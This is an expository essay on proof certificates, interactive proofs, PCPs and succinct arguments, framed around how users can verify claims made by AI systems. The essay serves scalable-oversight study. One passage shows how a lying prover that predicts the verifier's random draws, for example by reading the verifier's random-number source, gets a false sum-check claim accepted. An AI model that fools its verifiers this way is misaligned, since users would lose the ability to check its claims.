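Because primes have certificates, questions about factors have short certificates for both yes and no answers. For example, the factors 83 and 97, with proofs that both are prime, show that 8,051 has no divisor between 2 and 50. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, counts factoring among the edge cases that belong to both NP and co-NP. Most theorists doubt that such problems are NP-complete, so factoring could be easy even if 3-SAT is hard. RSA-896 shows how well a certificate can work, but it is not a typical problem in NP.

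### Why P ≠ NP gives no ratio for a given task

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check. But NP includes only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP wouldn't show that checking is usually easier than doing.

Many questions do not seem to have a short certificate. A certificate that White can force a win at chess would have to include a reply to every move Black might make, and the obvious certificate grows exponentially with the size of the board. Sometimes checking an answer is harder than producing it. In an example from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, it is easy to write a program that eventually halts, but no general method can tell whether a given program halts.

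Even for questions in NP, P ≠ NP would mean only that no polynomial-time method solves every case. A method might still be fast on nearly all the cases people meet. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables, although they can fail on small formulas designed to be difficult. P ≠ NP also allows a method that takes *n* to the power log log *n* steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but is only about *n*⁴·³ at a million variables (with logarithms to base 2).

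Even if P = NP, the fastest method might take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be too slow to use. Basu and Sabin (2026) make the same point about encryption in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. They note that a proof that P = NP would not necessarily provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

P ≠ NP doesn't determine how much easier a particular output is to check than to produce, so a user who wants to know has to measure both. The ratio of producing to checking was about a billion to one for RSA-896, and 23 divisions to one multiplication for 8,051.

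### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists relied on a more exact assumption about how hard it is to find answers, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cook describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or roughly 2⁰·⁶⁹ⁿ. Later methods lowered the constant in the exponent further, but ETH implies that no method can lower it below some positive limit.

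ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP. For example, if the fastest method for 3-SAT took 2 to the power √*n* steps, ETH would be false but there would still be no polynomial-time method. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that to refute ETH, it is enough to find, for each *c* > 0, a method that takes 2ᶜⁿ steps, times a polynomial.

AI models at two companies did this independently. OpenAI announced its result on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day or so, and reports that a Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

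Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, it is a polynomial in *n* + *m* multiplied by 2ᴱ, where

E = *C* · *n* · (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

and *C* is a constant. The fraction (log log *n*) / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so E eventually falls below *cn* for every *c* > 0, which refutes ETH. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Take logarithms to base 2 and suppose that *C* is just 1. At 65,536 variables the fraction equals 1, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every assignment. It falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

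The real algorithms need much larger inputs than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to work out how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

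Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that an improved version would beat the best earlier methods only on general formulas with more than about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm of the same broad design, however its constants are adjusted, would help below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

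In theory, the refutation does bear directly on how finding an answer compares with checking one. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that extends it to every question in NP. If a verifier with a certificate needs *T* steps to confirm a claim, a computer can decide the claim without the certificate in 2 to the power *o*(*T*) steps, where the exponent shrinks toward zero as a fraction of *T* as *T* grows. The certificate therefore saves slightly less work than people thought, though still an enormous amount.

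*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of other results depended on ETH. It shows that many of them still hold, with slightly weaker figures, if ETH is replaced by the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990. This hypothesis implies that no method solves 3-SAT in only 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because E exceeds *n*⁰·⁹⁹ once *n* is large enough.

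According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation also gives faster methods for problems such as vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of junctions that touches every road on a map. But nobody has yet extended it to several problems in which the chosen junctions must form a connected network. The natural way to turn such a problem into a formula needs about *n* log *n* variables for *n* junctions, and the extra variables cancel out the saving.

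The refutation doesn't change how much work it takes someone using AI outputs today to find or confirm an answer. It does weaken the case for trusting unproved claims that a search is hard. ETH was a claim that no faster method exists, and the main evidence for it was that people had looked for one for decades without success.

### VP, VNP and the open question

In November, AI models proved a result in the other direction, that a certain calculation is hard. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant subtracts half of these products, while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that calculating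 the determinant of an *n* × *n* table takes only about *n*³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no *algebraic circuit*, a formula-like procedure that uses only addition, multiplication and constants, can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP and VNP are the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on November 23. The proofs cover every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

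Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. Up to a constant in the exponent, the number of steps must be at least *n* to the power of the cube root of log *n*, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. But if that constant is 1, the bound for a table with 1,000 rows is only about *n*¹·⁹, less than the number of entries in the table. Like P ≠ NP, the theorem is about growth and implies little about tables of a practical size.

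VP ≠ VNP also does not settle whether finding is harder than checking. An algebraic circuit, unlike an ordinary program, cannot compare two numbers or look at their individual digits. Also, the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s counts solutions, such as the ways to give each of *n* workers a different job that they can do. Finding one such assignment takes only polynomial time. The theorem supports P ≠ NP mainly because theorists had long regarded it as a preliminary step. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after this result.

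P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin describe it as unsolved, although they quote Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on the problem by more than a hundred AI agents. The agents had proved hundreds of small supporting results within a day, but none settled the question.

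A user can rely on a certificate whether or not P = NP. Multiplying the factors of RSA-896 would be just as quick and conclusive if factoring were easy. A practical proof that P = NP would help with checking, because a fast method for finding satisfying assignments would also show when none exists. Users could then confirm many "no flaw exists" claims without a certificate. The case against premise 3, that users cannot confirm what they could not have produced, therefore does not depend on P ≠ NP.

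Checks based on cryptography are different because a new algorithm could defeat them. A digital signature certifies that a file came from the holder of a secret key, and it is convincing only if nobody else can compute one. If an AI found a fast way to forge signatures, the check would accept false claims. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an algorithm that an AI has already discovered for two lattice problems underlying some of the main replacements for RSA. The algorithm needs a quantum computer, and its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Theorists had assumed the problems were hard even for quantum computers. Aaronson adds that the algorithm would apparently be too slow to use even on a large working quantum computer.

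## Questioning the AI when no short certificate is known

When an AI makes a claim with no known short certificate, such as that a design has no flaws, the user may still be able to test it by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover and a verifier exchange messages before the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. This can do more than a certificate only if the prover can't predict all the questions, so the verifier chooses them partly at random. If the prover could predict them all, it could write out its answers in advance, and that text would be a certificate.

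### Telling two graphs apart

A *graph* is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, like people and their friendships. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and a renaming that works is a short certificate of this. But Drecun (2026) notes in *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* that there is no known polynomial-size certificate that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. Trying every renaming is impractical, since 100 points have about 10¹⁵⁸ of them.

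Suppose graph A is a ring of six friends and graph B is two separate triangles. Everyone has exactly two friends in both, but no renaming turns one into the other. A verifier who cannot see this can test the claim with a protocol that Shu and colleagues use as their example:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick A or B.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
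3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. Here it only has to look for triangles. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. A lying prover passes one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million.

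People rarely need an AI's help to compare graphs. Drecun writes that existing software has arguably solved the problem for practical purposes, although users have to trust complicated programs. Drecun's own program, which works on graphs with hundreds of points, also produces a certificate that its list of a graph's symmetries is complete. In theory, the problem is close to easy, though nobody has found a polynomial-time method. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives a method that takes at most about *n* to the power log *n* steps for *n* points, up to a constant in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, that is about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 points, compared with about 10³⁰⁰ under the best earlier bound.

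### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* applies to far more questions. The prover claims that the values of a formula *g* add up to a certain total over all combinations of 0s and 1s for its *n* variables. The verifier can calculate *g* for any one combination, but there are 2ⁿ of them, too many to go through.

Take *g* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, and suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. This example is small enough to check directly: *x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 in two of the eight combinations and *x*₃ equals 1 in four. The protocol works modulo 97, which means that each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. It eliminates one variable per round by putting a random number in its place:

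1. The prover adds up *g* over *x*₂ and *x*₃ only, leaving *x*₁ as an unknown *X*, and sends the result, 2*X* + 2. The verifier tests whether the values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 add up to the claimed total: 2 + 4 = 6. It then draws a random number, 5, and calculates 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. The prover now has to show that *g* totals 12 when *x*₁ = 5.
2. The prover keeps *x*₁ = 5, leaves *x*₂ as the unknown, and sends 10*X* + 1. The verifier tests that 1 + 11 = 12, draws 7, and calculates 10 × 7 + 1 = 71.
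3. With *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 7, the prover sends 35 + *X*. The verifier tests that 35 + 36 = 71, draws 10, and calculates 35 + 10 = 45.
4. No variables are left, so the verifier calculates *g*(5, 7, 10) = 5 × 7 + 10 = 45 for itself. The numbers match, and it accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. The true line for round 1, 2*X* + 2, would fail the test at once, because 2 + 4 is not 7. So the prover has to send a different line, such as 3*X* + 2, which passes because 2 + 5 = 7. But when the verifier draws 5, this line gives 17, and the true value is 12. The prover now has a new false total to defend, and the same thing happens in the next two rounds:

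| Round | True line | False line | Test of the false line | Draw | False value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* + 2 | 3*X* + 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 10*X* + 1 | 15*X* + 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 7 | 106, or 9 modulo 97 | 71 |
| 3 | *X* + 35 | 36*X* + 35 | 35 + 71 = 106, or 9 modulo 97 | 10 | 395, or 7 modulo 97 | 45 |

At the end the prover needs *g*(5, 7, 10) to be 7, but the verifier calculates 45 and rejects the claim.

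A lying prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to draw a number at which the true and false lines agree. If the verifier had drawn 0 in round 1, both lines would have given 2, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Because 97 is prime, two different lines agree for at most one of the 97 possible draws. The prover's chance of escaping is therefore at most 1 in 97 in each round, and at most 3/97, or about 3%, over the three rounds. The verifier must also reject any answer that is not a straight line, since a curve could agree with the true line at more points.

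In general, if *g* has *n* variables, none raised to a power above *d*, and the prime is *p*, the soundness error is at most *nd*/*p*. The verifier can make this error as small as needed by choosing a larger prime. With *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 97, the liar in the example would escape detection less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

The protocol can show that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, a kind of claim for which no short certificate is known. The clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*z*, which equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The product of the expressions for all the clauses equals 1 for each assignment that satisfies every clause and 0 for the rest. Its total over all assignments is the number of solutions, so the prover claims that the total is 0. The prime *p* must exceed the number of assignments, because otherwise a formula with exactly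 *p* solutions would also have a total of 0 modulo *p*.

With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the verifier asks 300 questions instead of going through 2³⁰⁰ assignments. The powers of the variables add up to at most 3,600, so the soundness error is at most 3,600/2³⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁸⁶. The same method can check whether some 1,000-bit input crashes the program from the previous section, because "this input makes the program crash" can be translated into a 3-SAT formula.

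The prover's job is much harder, because the prover must add up an astronomical number of terms for its first answer unless it knows a shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether such counting is possible in polynomial time. An AI might use a clever argument to establish that a formula has no solution and still be unable to play the prover's part.

### Interactive proofs and polynomial memory

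*IP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved at the end of 1989 that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE).

One example is chess on an *n* × *n* board, with a rule that every game ends after *n*³ moves. A computer can find out whether White can force a win by playing through every possible game, erasing each one before it starts the next. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little more memory than a single game takes up. The question is therefore in PSPACE, so a powerful enough prover can convince a verifier that White can force a win, and the prover doesn't have to write out an exponentially long certificate.

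The proof of the theorem extends sum-check to statements like "White can force a win", which means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on. If *a* and *b* stand for the truth of two options, "both" becomes *ab* and "at least one" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Each of these multiplications can double the highest power of a variable. The prover's answers would soon be too long to read, so the proof adds rounds that keep the powers low.

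According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), PSPACE also contains everything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time. So in principle an ordinary computer can check a quantum computation by questioning a strong enough prover. The post also describes a result from around 1990 by László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund. They showed that a verifier who questions more than one prover can check claims whose certificates would be exponentially long, provided the provers cannot communicate during the questioning. This holds even if the provers agree on a story beforehand.

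Nobody has proved that the verifier couldn't do these computations alone. If P ≠ NP, some questions in PSPACE have no polynomial-time method, but P ≠ NP is also unproven. If PSPACE equals P, the verifier could answer every such question without a prover. Either way, premise 3 of the argument, that users cannot confirm what they could not have produced, fails for every question in PSPACE if the prover is powerful enough.

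### Delegating a computation

A real AI has limited computing power, so theorists also look for protocols in which an honest prover needs little more work than the computation itself takes. Sum-check already achieves this for some tasks. Suppose a user wants to know how many triangles of mutual friends there are among 1,024 people. The friendship table has about a million entries, with *a*(*u*, *v*) = 1 if *u* and *v* are friends and 0 otherwise. Adding up

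*a*(*u*, *v*) · *a*(*v*, *w*) · *a*(*u*, *w*)

over all choices of three people counts each triangle six times, and the sum has about a billion terms.

Ten binary digits are enough to number each person, so the sum runs over thirty variables that are each 0 or 1, and sum-check takes thirty rounds. A standard formula extends the table to inputs other than 0 and 1. In the final step, the verifier needs three values of this formula, and computing each takes roughly one pass through the table. The verifier therefore handles a few million entries instead of a billion terms. The honest prover does only a few times as much work as adding up the billion terms.

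In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a protocol of this kind for a broad class of computations. It arranges a computation as layers of additions and multiplications, each using only the results of the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and sum-check reduces it to a claim about the layer below. This repeats layer by layer until the claim is about the input. The verifier has the input, so it can check that last claim itself. The protocol stays sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

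The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, so this method saves the most work on tasks that split into many parallel parts, and little on long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), later work by Omer Reingold and colleagues has the best results for computations that use limited memory.

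Delegation confirms only that the prover ran a given program correctly on a given input. If the program is a language model, the user can be sure that the answer came from that model, but the answer may still be wrong.

Shu and colleagues tested how well AI agents can play the prover. Every claim in their tests was true, and they built each problem around a hidden structure that made it solvable. Of 40 cases that needed several rounds of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 21 on average, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9. Some failures had nothing to do with the mathematics. In the analysed runs, 7 of Sol's 16 failures and 18 of Terra's 31 involved mistakes in following the protocol or using tools. So when an AI fails such a test, its claim may still be true.

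### Certainty without content

In some protocols, the verifier becomes sure that a claim is true and learns nothing else. Theorists call such a protocol a *zero-knowledge proof*. For example, suppose a prover knows a renaming that turns graph A into graph B. It wants to show that the graphs are isomorphic but keep the renaming secret:

1. The prover shuffles the names in graph A at random and sends the result, graph C.
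2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a renaming that turns either A or B into C.
3. The prover sends it, and the verifier confirms that it works.

An honest prover can always answer, because it knows how it shuffled A and can combine that with the secret renaming to show how B maps to C. If A and B are not isomorphic, C can match at most one of them, so a lying prover fails at least half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce its chance of success to about one in a million.

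The verifier could have made up the whole conversation alone. It could toss the coin first, shuffle whichever graph the coin picked, and then write down the messages in the usual order. The definition in Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, makes this exact. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every possible verifier, there is a *simulator*, a program no more powerful than an ordinary verifier, that imitates the conversation without the prover. For every true claim, the two must satisfy

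½ Σ |P(real conversation is *m*) − P(simulated conversation is *m*)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible conversations *m* and ε is close to zero. In the example ε is exactly zero.

The definition also covers dishonest verifiers, and the coin-toss test for graphs that are *not* isomorphic fails to meet it. A verifier that follows the rules already knows the right answer to each question, so it learns only that the claim is true. But a dishonest verifier could send a different graph and find out which of the two original graphs it matches. The prover can prevent this by first requiring the verifier to show that it already knows the answer.

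The verifier is confident because it tossed the coin after the prover had committed to graph C. Someone who reads the messages afterwards can't confirm that order, because anyone could have faked them. A saved record of the questioning is therefore not a certificate, and a second user who doesn't trust the first has to question the prover again.

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a user can be sure a claim is true without knowing why. That is enough when the user only needs a yes or a no, such as whether a program can crash. But some users need the content itself, such as a conference organizer who needs a timetable without conflicts and can't use a proof that merely shows one exists.

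### Unpredictable questions and exact claims

A prover that can predict the questions can defeat these protocols. For example, a prover might falsely claim that *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ totals 7, knowing that the verifier's first draw will be 5. It can send the line 45*X* + 78. The values at 0 and 1 are 78 and 123, which add up to 201, or 7 modulo 97, so the line passes the test. At 5 the line gives 303, or 12 modulo 97, which is the true value. The prover can then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier will always accept the false claim. An AI can also predict the questions if the verifier reuses a fixed list or draws random numbers on a computer that the AI can read. In sum-check, the verifier can announce each draw once the prover has sent its line, but in the coin-toss test for graphs, the toss must stay secret until the prover has answered.

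The claim also has to be stated mathematically. Sum-check ends with the verifier calculating *g* at numbers such as 5, 7 and 10, so *g* must be a formula that has values there. A hydrologist can judge whether a river plan is better with a certain dam (a variable set to 1) or without it (the variable set to 0). But no plan corresponds to setting that variable to 5, so the hydrologist cannot judge that case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE can fail when a computation relies on judgements that can be requested but not written out as a formula, and they propose having two AIs debate each other instead.

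For tasks such as judging whether a program does what an informal description asks, Hammond and Adam-Day instead train a weaker, trusted AI on examples with known answers so that it learns how to question a stronger one. The soundness of this verifier depends on its training. A verifier that is right on average may still accept particular bad programs, which a hostile prover would look for, so Hammond and Adam-Day also consider training it to do well in the worst case. However, that training can use only the available examples, while the soundness bound of sum-check holds for every false claim and every possible prover.

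## Checking a long proof by reading a few of its bits

In an interactive proof, the prover must be present to answer questions. A prover can instead write everything down in advance, in a format that lets a verifier catch a false claim by reading a few random places. Theorists call such a text a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. If the check is sound, a user can read a hundred bits of a billion-bit proof without having to take the rest on trust.

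A verifier can check a proof in the PCP format by reading a few random places, because any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in a large fraction of the places where the verifier might look. An ordinary proof may have only one wrong step among thousands, which a reader checking a few random places would probably miss.

### The PCP theorem

In the early 1990s Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, proved what is now known as the PCP theorem. It covers every claim in NP, that is, every claim that has a short certificate when it is true. For a claim of length *n*, the verifier tosses at most *c* log *n* coins, where *c* is a constant. It uses the results to choose *q* places in the proof and reads one bit at each. The number *q* is fixed, however long the claim and the proof are. Two conditions hold:

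- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every text offered as a proof at least half the time.

The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof to a manageable length. With *c* log₂ *n* tosses there are only *n*ᶜ possible outcomes, so across all of them the verifier can read at most *q* · *n*ᶜ places, and the proof needs no other bits. Repeating the check 20 times with new tosses lowers the soundness error to about one in a million. This bound holds however capable the author is, as long as the author finishes the proof before the verifier tosses the coins.

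The theorem applies to formal mathematics too, because "this statement has a formal proof of at most this length" is a claim in NP. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) gives an example of how much a proof's format can change. Given a mathematical statement and a 10,000-page limit on its proof, a computer can quickly calculate three numbers, *N*, *L* and *U*. The statement has a proof within the limit exactly when *N* has a divisor between *L* and *U*. The numbers might fill a million pages, but the new proof is just a divisor of *N*, in the way that 83 is a divisor of 8,051. The verifier still has to read the whole divisor, so this is not yet a PCP.

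Shortly before the PCP theorem, *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that the time needed to check it grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length. For a trillion-bit proof, that logarithm is about 40. Babai and colleagues suggested that "a single reliable PC" could use this method to monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running powerful but unreliable software.

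### The linearity test

A test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld shows how a few bits can reveal so much. It applies to a table that lists one bit, *f*(*x*), for every string *x* of *n* bits. All addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and strings add position by position. The table is *linear* if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for every *x* and *y*. This is the same as saying that *f*(*x*) is always the sum of the bits in certain fixed positions of *x*. For example, the sum of the first and third bits gives this table:

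| *x* | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier tests a table as follows:

1. Choose *x* and *y* at random.
2. Read *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*).
3. Accept if the first two add up to the third.

If *x* = 011 and *y* = 110, then *x* + *y* = 101. The table gives *f*(011) = 1, *f*(110) = 1 and *f*(101) = 0. Since 1 + 1 = 0, the verifier accepts. Suppose someone changes the last entry, *f*(111), from 0 to 1. The verifier catches this if it draws 011 and 100, because *f*(011) + *f*(100) = 1 + 1 = 0, but the entry for 111 is now 1. Of the 64 possible pairs, 18 reveal the change, or about 28%.

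In general, if a table differs from every linear table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, it fails the test with probability at least δ. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short proof. For each linear table *L*, let *a*(*L*) be the fraction of entries where *f* agrees with *L* minus the fraction where it differs. The squares of these numbers always add up to 1, and

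P(accept) = ½ + ½ Σ *a*(*L*)³.

Since *f* differs from every *L* in at least a fraction δ of places, no *a*(*L*) is larger than 1 − 2δ. Each cube is therefore at most 1 − 2δ times the corresponding square. The squares add up to 1, so the cubes add up to at most 1 − 2δ, and the probability of accepting is at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ. For the altered table above, the cubes add up to 0.4375, so the probability of accepting is ½ + ½(0.4375) = 46/64, which matches the count of pairs.

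If δ = 0.1, a bad table passes one round at most 90% of the time and passes all 44 rounds less than 1% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097. The verifier reads at most 132 bits in total, regardless of the table's size.

A table with a few wrong entries will usually pass, and a hostile author might put a wrong entry where it matters. To find the value at *x* safely, the verifier can pick a random *y* and add *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*) instead of reading the entry at *x*. O'Donnell and Tan show that if at most a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, this sum is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. In the altered table, the entry for 111 is wrong, but the entries for 010 and 101 still give the right value, 0 + 0 = 0.

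### Spreading one error across the whole proof

A linear table can serve as a redundant encoding of a shorter text. To encode the text 101, the prover lists the sum of every selection of its bits, which gives the table above. The encoding of 100 is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which differs from that table in four of the eight entries. The tables of any two different texts differ in exactly half their entries, even if the texts differ in only one bit.

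The same redundancy helps the verifier detect a single broken requirement. Suppose a text must satisfy 200 equations, each fixing the sum of some of its bits, and it breaks just one. As with the conference schedule, checking one equation at random would almost always miss the error. Instead, the verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the ones that come up heads. Half the time, the sum includes the broken equation, and the combined equation fails. The left side of the combined equation is also a sum of selected bits of the text, so it is a single entry in the table, which the verifier can recover with two reads. As *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains, the linearity test comes first so that the verifier can then treat the table as the encoding of some text and check only whether that text is acceptable.

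Such equations are easy to solve without a prover. Harder problems such as 3-SAT also involve products of bits, and the prover can supply a second table for those. But a table for a 300-bit text has 2³⁰⁰ entries, far too many to write down. Arora and colleagues get a proof of polynomial length by using more compact encodings based on polynomials, like those in the sum-check protocol, and by having one verifier check another's decisions.

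Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof, which Radhakrishnan and Sudan explain. It starts with a graph whose points must each be given one of three colours. Each line is a requirement that its two ends have different colours. If three colours are not enough, every colouring breaks at least one requirement, but perhaps only one in a million. Each step of Dinur's method replaces the requirements with a new set in which the smallest fraction that a colouring must break is at least twice as large, up to a fixed limit. A step makes the graph larger by only a constant factor, and 20 steps are enough for a million requirements. The verifier then picks one requirement at random and reads the colours at its two ends.

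According to Radhakrishnan and Sudan, the verifier in the original theorem had to read about a million bits to reject false claims half the time. Johan Håstad reduced this to three. His *On Approximating NP-Hard Optimization Problems* describes a verifier that adds three bits of the proof modulo 2 and accepts or rejects based on the result. It accepts a false claim only slightly more than half the time, but in rare cases it also rejects a correct proof. Unless P = NP, a verifier of this kind cannot avoid such rejections, because each possible check is an equation in three bits, and if a correct proof satisfied all of them, a computer could quickly decide the claim by solving the equations.

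Håstad's encoding, the *long code*, is extremely redundant. It lists the value of every possible yes-or-no function of a text, which takes 256 bits for a three-bit text and more than four billion for a five-bit one. Håstad uses it only on small pieces of the proof.

### Succinct arguments and SNARKs

If an AI keeps the long proof itself and sends bits on request, it can make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Designers choose one for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The protocol works like this:

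1. The prover writes the PCP, divides it into blocks and computes a fingerprint of each block. It then computes fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, and so on until one is left.
2. It sends this last fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, to the verifier.
3. The verifier chooses random places in the PCP.
4. The prover sends the blocks at those places and the fingerprints that connect them to the last one, and the verifier recomputes the connections.

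For a trillion blocks, each connection takes about 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes. The prover can't change a block after step 2 without finding two texts with the same fingerprint.

Silvio Micali then removed the need for a conversation. The prover chooses the places to check by applying the hash function to its last fingerprint, and publishes everything as one short text that anyone can check later. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum place Micali's result in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function's outputs as if they were random. A cheating prover can now try many false proofs in private until the chosen places happen to miss the errors, so the chance that any one false proof passes has to be far smaller than in a live exchange.

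Computer scientists call these texts *succinct arguments*. They say "argument" rather than "proof" because a prover with unlimited computing power could forge one. *How to Avoid Debate* traces today's SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) back to Kilian and Micali. "Of knowledge" means that a prover who can convince the verifier must have a certificate.

Many current systems prove that a program ran correctly. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes how they record the run in a table with one row for each processor step. The prover shows that every row follows from the one before, so longer runs take more computation to prove.

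The resulting proofs can be very small. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) reports a proof of about 223,000 bytes in the STARK format and one of 260 bytes in the Groth16 format. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) explains that the smaller kind depends on elliptic-curve cryptography and a trusted setup. In this setup, someone generates secret numbers and has to destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

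Checking a proof is often quick, but producing one is slow. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), checking took between 0.04 and 0.73 seconds for processes of up to 30 steps, while generating the proof took 99.6% of the running time. *Prezta* (2026), a system that proves a computer applied its access rules correctly, needed about 14 or 28 seconds per proof, and 3.8 seconds even for an empty program.

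Checking isn't always fast, either. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) measured proofs that a compiler had translated a file correctly. They ranged from 0.2 to 114 megabytes and took 48 to 69 seconds to check. One of the files was 140 bytes long, and recompiling it would have been much faster than checking the proof.

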